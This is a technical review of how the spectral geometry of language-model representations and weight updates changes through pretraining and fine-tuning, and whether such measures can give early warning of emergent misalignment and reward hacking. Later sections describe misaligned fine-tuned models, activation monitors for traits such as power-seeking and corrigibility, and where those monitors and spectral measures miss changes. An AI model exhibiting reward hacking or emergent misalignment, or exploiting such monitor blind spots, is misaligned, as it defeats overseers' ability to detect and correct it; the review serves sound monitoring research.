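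For TriviaQA questions, the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, computed under both Pythia and the count-based ∞-gram model. The memorisation score is the Spearman (rank) correlation between the two sets of probabilities. A score of 1 would mean that both models rank the answers in exactly the same order.

The longest match used by the ∞-gram model had four tokens or fewer in 72% of cases and five or fewer in 89%, so the score measures agreement with short-range statistics.

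In all five Pythia models, the score rose while RankMe was rising, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Li and colleagues infer that models learn short-range patterns during the expansion, and the similar timing across model sizes supports this. But "memorisation" is a misleading name for the score, because it can be high without the model reproducing any training text, and it can stop rising because the model has started to predict better than the counts do.

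### Question answering

SciQ accuracy improved during both the expansion and the compression. TriviaQA accuracy rose suddenly at about the time the memorisation score stopped rising, so most of its improvement came during the compression. Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA requires a model to use information from the whole question, and that models learn to do this mainly in the last phase.

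The two tests also differ in how they give credit, which could produce the same contrast. A model gets a SciQ question right if it scores the correct option above three others, but on TriviaQA it has to produce the answer itself. If the probability of each token in a four-token answer rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, the probability of the complete answer rises from about 1% to 13% to 66%, so most of the gain comes late. Tracking the log-probability of the correct answers during training would help separate the two explanations. Scoring alone would not explain why the rise comes just as the memorisation score levels off in models of several sizes, so Li and colleagues' proposal remains plausible.

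They also correlated SciQ accuracy with the spectral measures across the checkpoints of each model.

| Model | Accuracy and RankMe | Accuracy and αReQ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −0.76 | 0.81 |
| Pythia 1.4B | −0.71 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 2.8B | −0.64 | 0.69 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.89 | 0.84 |
| Pythia 12B | −0.84 | 0.84 |
| OLMo-2 1B | −0.62 | 0.54 |

The p-values are tiny, but they imply only about 20 checkpoints per Pythia model. The calculation also treats those checkpoints as independent, although each one continues training from the last. A shared trend could produce much of the correlation, as it could for entropy and Fourier alignment in the grokking experiments.

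The signs of the correlations are also hard to interpret, because SciQ accuracy rises while RankMe is rising and keeps rising while RankMe falls. The overall correlation therefore depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. A single RankMe value is also a poor measure of how far a model has progressed, because the model passes through that value once as RankMe rises and again as it falls.

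### A toy model of the phases

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a much simpler model, trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy. It multiplies an input by a matrix θ to get a representation f with d numbers, then takes the dot product of f with each class's own vector w. A softmax turns these dot products into probabilities. The classes play the role of tokens.

For an input whose right answer is class c, a step of gradient descent changes the representation in proportion to

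(1 − p_c) · w_c − Σ p_j · w_j, summed over the wrong answers j,

where p_j is the probability the model gives to class j. The representation moves towards the vector of its own class and away from the others, and it moves less as the model becomes more confident. The class vectors obey a matching rule. Each w moves towards the representations of its own examples and away from the rest.

A class gets one of these pulls per example in each pass through the data, so common classes separate first. Li and colleagues call this primacy bias.

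They also show that if the class vectors and the representations start with the same singular values along matching directions, their singular values and directions continue to match during training. Each singular value σ then changes at the rate −η · g · σ, where η is the learning rate and g depends on the current prediction errors along that direction. Because σ is a factor in this rate, strong directions tend to grow more than weak ones. Li and colleagues call this selection bias and interpret it as a tendency to put new information into directions that are already dominant.

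However, proportional growth doesn't lower the effective rank. If singular values of 2 and 1 both grow by 10%, to 2.2 and 1.1, the larger one gains twice as much but still holds 80% of the variance. The spectrum becomes more concentrated only if g also favours the dominant direction. The evidence for compression in the toy model therefore comes more from the simulation than from the theorem.

In the simulation, the phases unfold as follows.

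1. The common classes separate from one another, and the main directions of the class vectors line up with those of the representations.
2. The whole cloud of representations expands as the model becomes more confident about the common classes, and the effective rank rises.
3. The rare classes start to form clusters of their own. There are fewer dimensions than classes, so the model has no unused directions left for them and reuses the existing ones. After about 200 steps, the largest eigenvalue grows faster than the second, and RankMe falls.

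Li and colleagues then removed the conditions one at a time. The compression disappeared when the classes were equally common, or when there were at least as many dimensions as classes. When they replaced cross-entropy with squared error, the representations only expanded and then levelled off.

These controls show which conditions compression requires in the toy model, under strong assumptions that include a linear network and inputs that don't interfere with one another. Real language models nearly always meet all three conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others, vocabularies are much larger than layer widths, and the loss is cross-entropy. Comparing released models therefore can't show whether the conditions matter in practice. A better test would be to train a small transformer on text split into single characters. With 100 characters and 512 dimensions, each character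 can have its own direction, so the toy model predicts no compression.

Li and colleagues suggest that the same refinement may help to explain grokking, but the toy model does not support this. In the addition experiments of Truong and colleagues, the entropy of the representations fell even though neither of the model's conditions on the data held. The 97 possible answers were about equally common, and the layer had 128 neurons.

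### Removing directions and keeping them

Li and colleagues ran their SciQ ablation on six models, including Pythia 1B. They either removed the 10 or 50 leading eigenvectors of the representations or kept only those. Random guessing would score 25%. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, intact | Change without top 10 | Change without top 50 | Accuracy, only top 10 | Accuracy, only top 50 |
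|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 83.8% | +1.1 | −0.3 | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 86.6% | −1.1 | −0.7 | 23.2% | 32.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 88.4% | −0.4 | −1.1 | 21.9% | 31.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.6% | −0.3 | +1.0 | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 95.3% | −1.0 | +0.1 | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 97.0% | −0.4 | 0.0 | 15.5% | 30.8% |

Removing the leading directions changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. Keeping only the top 10 directions left every model at or below chance, and keeping the top 50 left them slightly above chance.

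Li and colleagues count this in favour of RankMe, which measures the whole spectrum, but it also points to a problem with the measure. Suppose a layer has 1,000 directions whose eigenvalues decline as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The top 10 hold 39% of the variance, and the effective rank is about 180. Deleting those 10 raises it to about 470. That is a larger proportional change than most of the expansion phase, yet a deletion of this kind made almost no difference in the SciQ test. A large change in RankMe can therefore come from directions that hardly affect the answers.

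The test is also hard to reconcile with the account of the last phase. If compression improves a model by putting information into its dominant directions, deleting those directions should make the model worse. Li and colleagues reply that the final phase strengthens some directions while keeping information spread over the rest. That may be right, but then it isn't clear that the strengthening is what improves the answers.

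Multiple-choice scoring might hide some of the damage. If the dominant directions mostly raise or lower the scores of all four options together, for instance by encoding how common a word is, deleting them would leave the ranking of the options unchanged but could still ruin the model's free text. The test also used only two cut-offs. To check directly whether RankMe counts the directions in use, one could keep only that many directions and see whether the model still works.

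### Two families, and phases that recur

Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. They repeated the measurements on different subsets of the probe text, but they used other developers' training runs and had no repeats with different random seeds. The Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order with the same settings, so an effect of the data order or the schedule would appear at every size. Agreement among the five sizes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent runs would be.

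The sequence does not always end after three phases. RankMe expanded and compressed again in the later part of OLMo-2 7B's training. In the same paper's fine-tuning experiments, Li and colleagues also report that RankMe in OLMo-2 1B rises with more pretraining, even though it correlates negatively with that model's SciQ accuracy. Both can be true if the checkpoints they fine-tuned come from a second expansion. They give no numerical rule for where a phase begins or ends, so one can't tell a final compression from a temporary one during a run, or compute a lead time from the phases.

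The learning rate is another possible cause of the late fall in RankMe. It declines over most of pretraining in both families, following a cosine curve in Pythia and a straight line in OLMo-2. Separating its effect from the effect of learning requires models trained with different learning rate schedules.

### Comparing 108 small models

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained their own language models in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings. They trained 18 versions of each size, varying the batch size, weight decay, learning rate, learning rate decay, or amount of training text (8 to 128 billion tokens). They compared finished models and did not follow the three phases through training.

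They mostly analyzed the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last representation into token scores, but they also measured the last-token representations that Li and colleagues studied. They computed effective rank from singular-value shares. The table shows the rank correlation between effective rank and the loss on text like the training data. A negative number means that models with higher effective rank tended to have lower loss.

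| Adjusted for | Unembedding matrix | Last-token representations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.70 | 0.77 |
| Model size and amount of training text | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

Before any adjustment, better models had a higher rank in the unembedding matrix and a lower rank in the representations. After the adjustments, both correlations almost disappeared. Adding either rank to a prediction based on model size, computation and training text changed the share of variance explained by less than one percentage point.

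The correlations depend on the method of adjustment, though. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed the effect of size and training text with a standard scaling-law formula instead of a straight line, both correlations stayed above 0.7 in absolute value. They put more trust in the strictest version, which controls for all the settings at once. For the unembedding matrix, their paper reports that version's correlation as −0.13 in one place and −0.26 in another, both of which are weak.

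The same objection applies to the correlations within the runs of Li and colleagues, because later checkpoints have seen more training tokens, which raises accuracy regardless of the spectrum. The small models don't refute the three phases, since a measure can track a single run closely and still be useless for ranking finished runs. But they do make it less likely that lower RankMe is good in itself. Kulkarni and colleagues reverse the earlier study's finding when they say it links low rank to memorisation and high rank to generalisation. Li and colleagues found that the memorisation score peaked when rank was high.

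#### What moves the rank

Training settings strongly affected the effective rank of the unembedding matrix. Small batches lowered it, especially in the smallest models. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that common tokens dominate the updates when batches are small, which fits the role of skewed frequencies in the toy model. Stronger weight decay kept the rank higher, contrary to the pruning account of grokking but consistent with the MLPs of Mehendale and Chopra, in which weight decay limited the growth of the leading directions. The loss did not consistently track the rank. It was lowest at intermediate batch sizes, and the best weight decay depended on model size.

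The rank of the representations varied much less. It hardly changed with batch size and had no consistent relationship with the amount of training text, but models whose learning rate decayed less ended with lower-rank representations. If the same holds in larger models, learning-rate decay is unlikely to cause the drop in RankMe late in pretraining.

#### Low rank without damage

The smallest Pythia models get worse towards the end of pretraining, which earlier work attributed to the falling rank of the unembedding matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues confirmed that the loss of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model rose as the rank dropped sharply. When they trained a model with a matching configuration, but with attention and the MLP applied one after the other instead of in parallel, neither the loss nor the rank deteriorated. A further version, trained on 8 billion tokens with a batch size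 of 32, ended with a much lower rank but still showed no rise in loss.

So low rank does not by itself cause the late damage. How fast the rank falls may matter, since it dropped abruptly in the model that deteriorated and gradually in the one that didn't. Some of Pythia's behaviour may also be peculiar to that family, which is a reason for caution because most of the models in the study by Li and colleagues are Pythia models.

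The rank of the unembedding matrix did provide some information that the loss did not. Some of the smallest models trained with weak weight decay had a good loss despite a very low rank, but they got much worse when Kulkarni and colleagues rounded their weights to lower precision. In the 4-million-parameter models, the loss after rounding rose almost steadily as the rank fell. At 75 million parameters, the relationship was inconsistent.

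### A change of training data

The models discussed so far train on one mixture of text from start to finish. Developers might also want to know when the training data changes during a run. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, reports that the spectrum of the parameter updates can signal such a change.

Xu saved checkpoints every 200 steps and used ten differences between consecutive checkpoints as the rows of a matrix. The matrix has large singular values in directions where the parameters keep moving, while random movement spreads over the remaining directions. Xu divided each singular value by the next. A ratio well above 1 indicates a gap between consistent movement and noise.

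The test model, a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on FineWeb up to step 17,600 and switched to OpenWebText, another collection of web pages, at step 17,800. The ratio of the third singular value to the fourth changed most steeply at step 18,000, and a second method, which adds up deviations over time, flagged step 18,200. Checkpoints were 200 steps apart, so the steepest change appeared at the first checkpoint after the switch.

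Validation loss gave a quicker signal. It fell from 3.333 to 3.291 over the 3,800 steps before the switch, then to 3.162 by step 17,800, a drop three times as large in a single interval. Xu acknowledges that at this scale, measuring the gap has no practical advantage over measuring validation loss.

It's also unclear whether the change in data caused the signal. The learning-rate schedule changed at the same step, from a cosine curve to a constant 0.00003, and the learning rate directly affects the updates. A run that changed the schedule but kept the same text would separate the two possible causes, but Xu doesn't report one. A rule that looks for the steepest change in a finished record always picks some step, even if nothing happened, so one successful run doesn't show how often the rule gives false alarms.

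Xu also chose the ratio after seeing the results. Of the possible ratios, that of the third singular value to the fourth correlated most strongly with validation loss, at 0.87. The ratio of the second to the third, which mattered most in a smaller model, correlated least, at 0.21. In the GPT-2 run, the paper's own rule for locating the boundary between movement and noise usually puts it after the first or second singular value, not the third.

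#### Lead times that depend on the window

In the same paper, whether the gap or the validation loss changes first depends on the number of differences in the table. With ten differences, the validation loss changed one checkpoint before the gap. With 20 they changed together, and with 30 the gap changed two checkpoints, or 400 steps, before the loss. The order also reversed in a smaller model with 51 million parameters, which Xu trained on simple stories. Xu attributes the reversal to wider windows averaging over more of the training history.

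The way the windows are dated might explain it instead. Xu defines each window by its first difference. If the correlations use that date, a window of 30 differences includes movement from up to 6,000 steps after its label, so a lead of 400 steps would not be surprising. The GPT-2 comparison also changes both the window and the ratio, which switches from the third and fourth singular values to the first and second.

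The smaller model provides one of the few repeated results in language-model pretraining. Across four random seeds, the ratio of the second singular value to the third rose, levelled off, and then collapsed at step 7,500 ± 300. Validation loss stabilised at the same checkpoint or the next one, so the collapse came at most 200 steps earlier, while one window covers 2,000 steps.

To make the method practical for large models, Xu suggests storing 100 random projections of each update instead of all its parameters. In the GPT-2 run, the projections changed the gap ratio by 5.7% on average. The ratio averaged only about 1.08, so the average error was nearly as large as the gap Xu was trying to measure.

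## Post-training, fine-tuning and shifts in conduct

After pretraining, whether the effective rank of a model's representations rises or falls depends on the training method. Li and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised RankMe, while reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowered it. There is very little direct evidence on whether developers can use changes in the spectrum as a warning that a model is picking up unwanted behaviour.

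### One model through three stages

Li and colleagues studied Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built from Llama 3.1 by applying SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They reran SFT and DPO with the published recipe to get intermediate checkpoints, and computed RankMe on the same web text they had used for the pretraining checkpoints. RankMe rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. Because these trends were steady, they contain no distinct event whose timing could be compared with a change in behaviour, so they can't give a lead time.

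They explain the rise during DPO by comparing its loss with that of contrastive methods such as SimCLR. For one pair of responses, the DPO loss is

−log( eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) ),

where a and b measure how much more likely the model makes the preferred and the rejected response than the reference model does. SimCLR's loss has the same form, with many wrong alternatives instead of one, and earlier work on images linked it to rising rank. The analogy is incomplete, though. SimCLR compares representations directly, but DPO compares the probabilities of whole responses, which a model can change without spreading out its representations.

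RLVR came last, after SFT and DPO had already raised the rank, so part of the fall during RLVR might only reverse that rise. Applying RLVR straight after pretraining would help to test this.

### Behaviour beside the rank

Li and colleagues also measured behaviour, but only the RLVR measurement used the model whose RankMe they had tracked through post-training.

| Stage | RankMe in Tülu 3.1 | Behavioural measurement | Model tested |
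|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Rises | After longer pretraining, lower loss on the fine-tuning dataset, higher loss on another dataset, and a win rate of 9% instead of 14% | OLMo-2 1B |
| DPO | Rises | No separate measurement | |
| RLVR | Falls | Ahead of the DPO model with 16 attempts per problem, behind it with 256 | Tülu 3.1 |

In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) experiment, OLMo-2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining were each fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 161,000 conversations. Checkpoints with more pretraining had lower loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations (in-distribution) but higher loss on AlpacaFarm, a different instruction dataset (out-of-distribution), although a figure caption in the paper describes the AlpacaFarm curve as levelling off.

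The win rate compares two copies of the same checkpoint, one fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH and the other on AlpacaFarm, which is closer to the test questions. Another language model judged which copy answered better. The Anthropic-HH copy won 14% of the comparisons when both copies came from the earlier checkpoint, and 9% when they came from one with more pretraining. Li and colleagues conclude that base models with a higher RankMe are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data.

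RankMe rose with the amount of pretraining in these checkpoints, so any other effect of longer pretraining could explain the result equally well. The win rate is also relative, so it would fall if the AlpacaFarm copy got better while the Anthropic-HH copy stayed the same. Neither measurement tests whether the rise in RankMe during SFT makes a model less robust.

The RLVR test used AMC-23, a set of American mathematics competition problems. Li and colleagues sampled 512 answers to each problem and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would be correct. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model scored higher at k = 16 than the DPO model it had started from, but at k = 256 it scored lower than both the DPO model and intermediate RLVR checkpoints.

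Suppose one model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another has a 50% chance on 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model solves about 28% of the problems and the second solves 60%. With 256 attempts, the first solves over 99% and the second still solves 60%. The second model is more reliable on the problems it can solve, but it can solve fewer of them.

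A narrower range of answers fits the idea that RLVR compresses representations, but RankMe does not measure the range of answers. If a model computes token scores directly from its last representations, doubling all those representations makes its predictions sharper and its samples less varied without changing RankMe. Researchers also disagree about what RLVR does to a model's abilities. According to *Capsule Lens* (2026), some find that it only makes existing solutions more likely, or even shrinks the set of problems a model can solve, while others find that prolonged reinforcement learning extends that set.

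### The spectrum of the weight update

RankMe describes the representations that result from training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead studied the change that preference training makes to the weights, in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weight matrices and learns a small addition to each. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices, which here limited its rank to 64. They computed each addition's effective rank from its singular-value shares and tracked the median over all the modified matrices.

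In a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the median effective rank fell early in training, partly recovered and then levelled off. A few leading singular values, which Zhang and colleagues call the head, pulled away from the rest, which they call the tail, but the tail did not disappear. They found the same pattern when they compared early and final spectra in 12 settings, including Qwen and Llama models, DPO, and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO.

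DPO can therefore concentrate the weight update while the representations spread over more directions. A change confined to one direction can raise or lower the entropy of the activations. The layer in the earlier example has an activation covariance with eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, and an effective rank of 3.36. An update that adds a variance of 2 along the first direction lowers the effective rank to 2.97, while adding the same variance along the third direction raises it to 3.60.

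Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train two LoRA adapters from the same base model. One run favoured tasks with short, direct calculations, and the other favoured tasks that required several steps. They split each adapter into its 16 largest singular directions (the head) and the remainder (the tail), then loaded each part alone into the base model. The head produced most of the visible change, while the tail left the model close to its original behaviour. When they combined the head from one run with the tail from the other, the model behaved like the model trained in the run that supplied the head.

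This concentration is partly automatic, because the head contains the largest singular values by definition. But training with only the head did not recover the full solution, particularly on unfamiliar problems, so the tail seems to matter for learning. The same spectral shape appeared in all 12 settings, which is more important for monitoring. A concentrated update is therefore a sign that preference training is changing the model, but the spectrum alone doesn't identify which behaviors the model is learning.

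Two studies of reinforcement learning found similarly limited changes. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), a single direction dominated the weight updates and was enough to recover much of the trained model's reasoning behaviour. Reinforcement learning barely changed perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, whereas SFT raised it substantially. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared models' internal features before and after training. SFT created many features nearly absent from the original model and erased others, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved the original set. The features SFT adds could help explain why it raises RankMe, but the preservation of features under reinforcement learning doesn't explain why RLVR lowers it.

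### Emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning sometimes has much broader effects than developers intend. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code recommended dangerous actions in unrelated conversations, and they called this emergent misalignment. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, point out that the training loss gives little sign of it, which makes emergent misalignment a natural test case for spectral entropy.

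No published study appears to have tracked spectral entropy or effective rank through fine-tuning to check whether it changes before emergent misalignment appears. The word "entropy" has another meaning in some of this literature. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for instance, measures next-token entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word, not how its activations spread over directions.

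The closest evidence on effective rank concerns a related failure, in which fine-tuning on ordinary data makes a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied Tülu, ranked fine-tuning examples by how much closer their representations were to harmful answers than to refusals. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples from Alpaca, a common instruction dataset, raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark from 3.5% to 39%. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples reduced it to zero.

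They then derived a matrix from each layer's representations of harmful questions and computed its effective rank. In all three models they tested, the effective rank was higher after fine-tuning on the highest-ranked examples, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. They suggest that more varied representations of harmful requests weaken the model's safety training.

The comparison uses models at the end of fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the rank rose before the model became less safe. It may also partly measure refusal, because a model that refuses every harmful question may represent those questions more uniformly, and a low rank would then reflect identical refusals. Response length is another possible cause, since the highest-ranked Alpaca examples for Llama 3 averaged 354 tokens and the lowest-ranked averaged 47.

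### Monitors that follow chosen traits

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they asked the model the same 30 questions under system prompts that encouraged the trait and under others that discouraged it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction for that trait.

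Every ten training steps, researchers ran 115 neutral prompts through each model, averaged the activations, and measured how far the average had moved along each of seven directions since the start of fine-tuning. A separate predictor for each model used these seven measurements to estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers. The researchers calibrated the predictors on four fine-tuning datasets and tested them on three others.

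The test covered 468 checkpoints from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints met this criterion. The last column shows AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

| Signal | Predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed, of 217 | False alarms, of 251 | AUROC |
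|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 4 | 5 | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Linear | 36 | 53 | 0.936 |
| Seven PCA directions | Linear | 39 | 5 | 0.957 |
| Size of the average activation shift | Random forest | 52 | 5 | 0.959 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 102 | 40 | 0.763 |

The PCA (principal component analysis) baseline used the directions along which the activations had shifted most, whether or not they related to alignment. The trait monitor clearly outperformed it with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can learn non-linear rules. With a linear predictor, however, the PCA baseline had the higher AUROC and far fewer false alarms. The trait monitor's advantage therefore comes from combining the trait directions with a flexible predictor. The choice of directions still mattered, since seven random directions missed 44% of dangerous checkpoints even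 with a random forest.

The monitor gave little advance warning. Among 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before misalignment crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a low-compute way to decide when to run full behavioural tests.

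#### Harmless training also moves the model

In a second experiment, Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the monitor merely detects fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the models on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and separately on safe answers to the same questions. The dangerous data produced misaligned answers 7.4 to 26.4% of the time, compared with at most 0.46% for the safe data. Yet in the Llama and Qwen models, the safe data moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as the dangerous data did. Ordinary fine-tuning could easily set off a false alarm in a monitor based only on the amount of movement.

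Movement along one fixed direction wasn't enough to show how misaligned a run was either. A single combination of the seven traits accounted for 78.6% of the variance in drift across the calibration runs. Two Llama runs had moved almost equally far along it, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The full set of seven trait values distinguished the two runs.

The trait monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when Nghiem and colleagues applied it to models they had fully fine-tuned, without LoRA. On a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint until they recalibrated it. The monitor also failed on models that started out misaligned. Unlike spectral entropy, it needs examples of dangerous fine-tuning for calibration.

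#### Other early signals

An informal experiment suggests that activations may reveal small amounts of bad data that behavioural tests miss. Its author fine-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on medical advice that was 5% to 100% bad. At 5%, the activations were 28% as far from those of a model trained only on good advice as they were at 100%. Language models that judged the answers flagged little until half the advice was bad, even with improved test questions. The experiment is exploratory, and it compared models trained on different shares of bad data rather than one model at different points in training. Comparing two models trained on different samples of good advice would show how much activations normally differ.

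Other possible early-warning signals have similar complications. *Emergent Misalignment*, a study of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, reports that hallucination increased 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour during medical fine-tuning. Hallucination also increased during fine-tuning on mathematics, but no malicious behaviour followed, so the signal would have been a false alarm. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Arnold and Lörch found that the size of the gradient peaks well before behaviour changes in this kind of fine-tuning. The same paper describes a spectral warning signal by Hennick and Corlouer, based on a density matrix for pairs of examples, but their work concerns training transitions in general.

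In reinforcement learning, the corresponding worry is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how developers calculate it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an index that flags extreme outliers in hidden states as an early sign of reward hacking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that as the share of bad training data rose, internal signals of reward hacking grew differently in Falcon, Llama and Qwen models. A threshold set on one model family might therefore not work on another.

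### A proposed spectral test

In an unreviewed note, *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment*, Gupta (2026) proposes a test that would need no examples of bad behaviour. The test takes the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and applies the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold, above which a learned direction separates from random noise in a spectrum.

The central result is that if r equally strong directions in an update share a total strength τ, measured relative to the noise, they stand out only when r is less than τ/√γ. Here γ is the ratio of the matrix's shorter side to its longer one. For a square matrix with τ = 4, three directions would stand out and four would not. Two updates of the same size could therefore look very different if they use different numbers of directions.

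To turn this into a test for misalignment, Gupta assumes that misaligned fine-tuning concentrates its changes in a few directions, while harmless fine-tuning of equal size spreads them over many. Gupta says that this assumption is unproven and that the whole approach depends on it. Earlier work supports the first half of the assumption, since researchers have induced emergent misalignment with a rank-one update.

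The second half looks doubtful. Zhang and colleagues found a concentrated head in the updates from ordinary preference training, and reinforcement learning for reasoning produced updates dominated by one direction. Neither result is conclusive, because Gupta's proposed comparison uses full fine-tuning and matches the size of the updates. But if harmless updates are concentrated too, the test would detect any training, harmful or not.

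Gupta also addresses the apparent conflict with *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, in which unsafe fine-tuning coincided with a higher effective rank. A concentrated weight update would lower the entropy of its own spectrum but could still make the model's activations on harmful questions more varied, as the example with four eigenvalues shows. A rise or fall in effective rank therefore has no fixed meaning for safety unless a researcher specifies the matrix.

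### Entropy and direction

In the earlier example of a four-direction layer with eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, variation along the third direction might reflect how formal an answer is, and variation along the fourth how readily the model recommends something dangerous. Fine-tuning that adds a variance of 2 to either direction would produce the same set of eigenvalues and raise the effective rank from 3.36 to 3.60. A developer watching only effective rank could not tell the change in style from the change in safety.

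Centring creates a second blind spot because it removes any shift that all the representations share. The trait monitor tracks the average representation, so it could detect a shift in a harmful direction that centred spectral entropy would miss.

| Change during fine-tuning | Centred spectral entropy | Average position along a chosen trait direction |
|---|---|---|
| Every representation shifts equally along the trait direction | No change | Changes |
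| Two directions swap variances while the average stays put | No change | No change |
| Variance grows along a minor direction that nobody chose to monitor | Changes | No change |

The last row is the best argument for keeping a spectral measure, because a list of traits can omit the one that matters. As a compromise, Gupta suggests measuring the angles between two models' leading directions. This would detect rotation that leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, but it would not identify the trait involved.

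Nghiem and colleagues' training runs would be good for testing spectral entropy directly because they include frequent checkpoints, measurements of misalignment and matched training on harmless data. The existing 115 prompts would be too few for layers with thousands of neurons. With a larger probe set, researchers could add effective rank as another baseline and compare how early each measure changes and how often each gives a false alarm on the harmless data.
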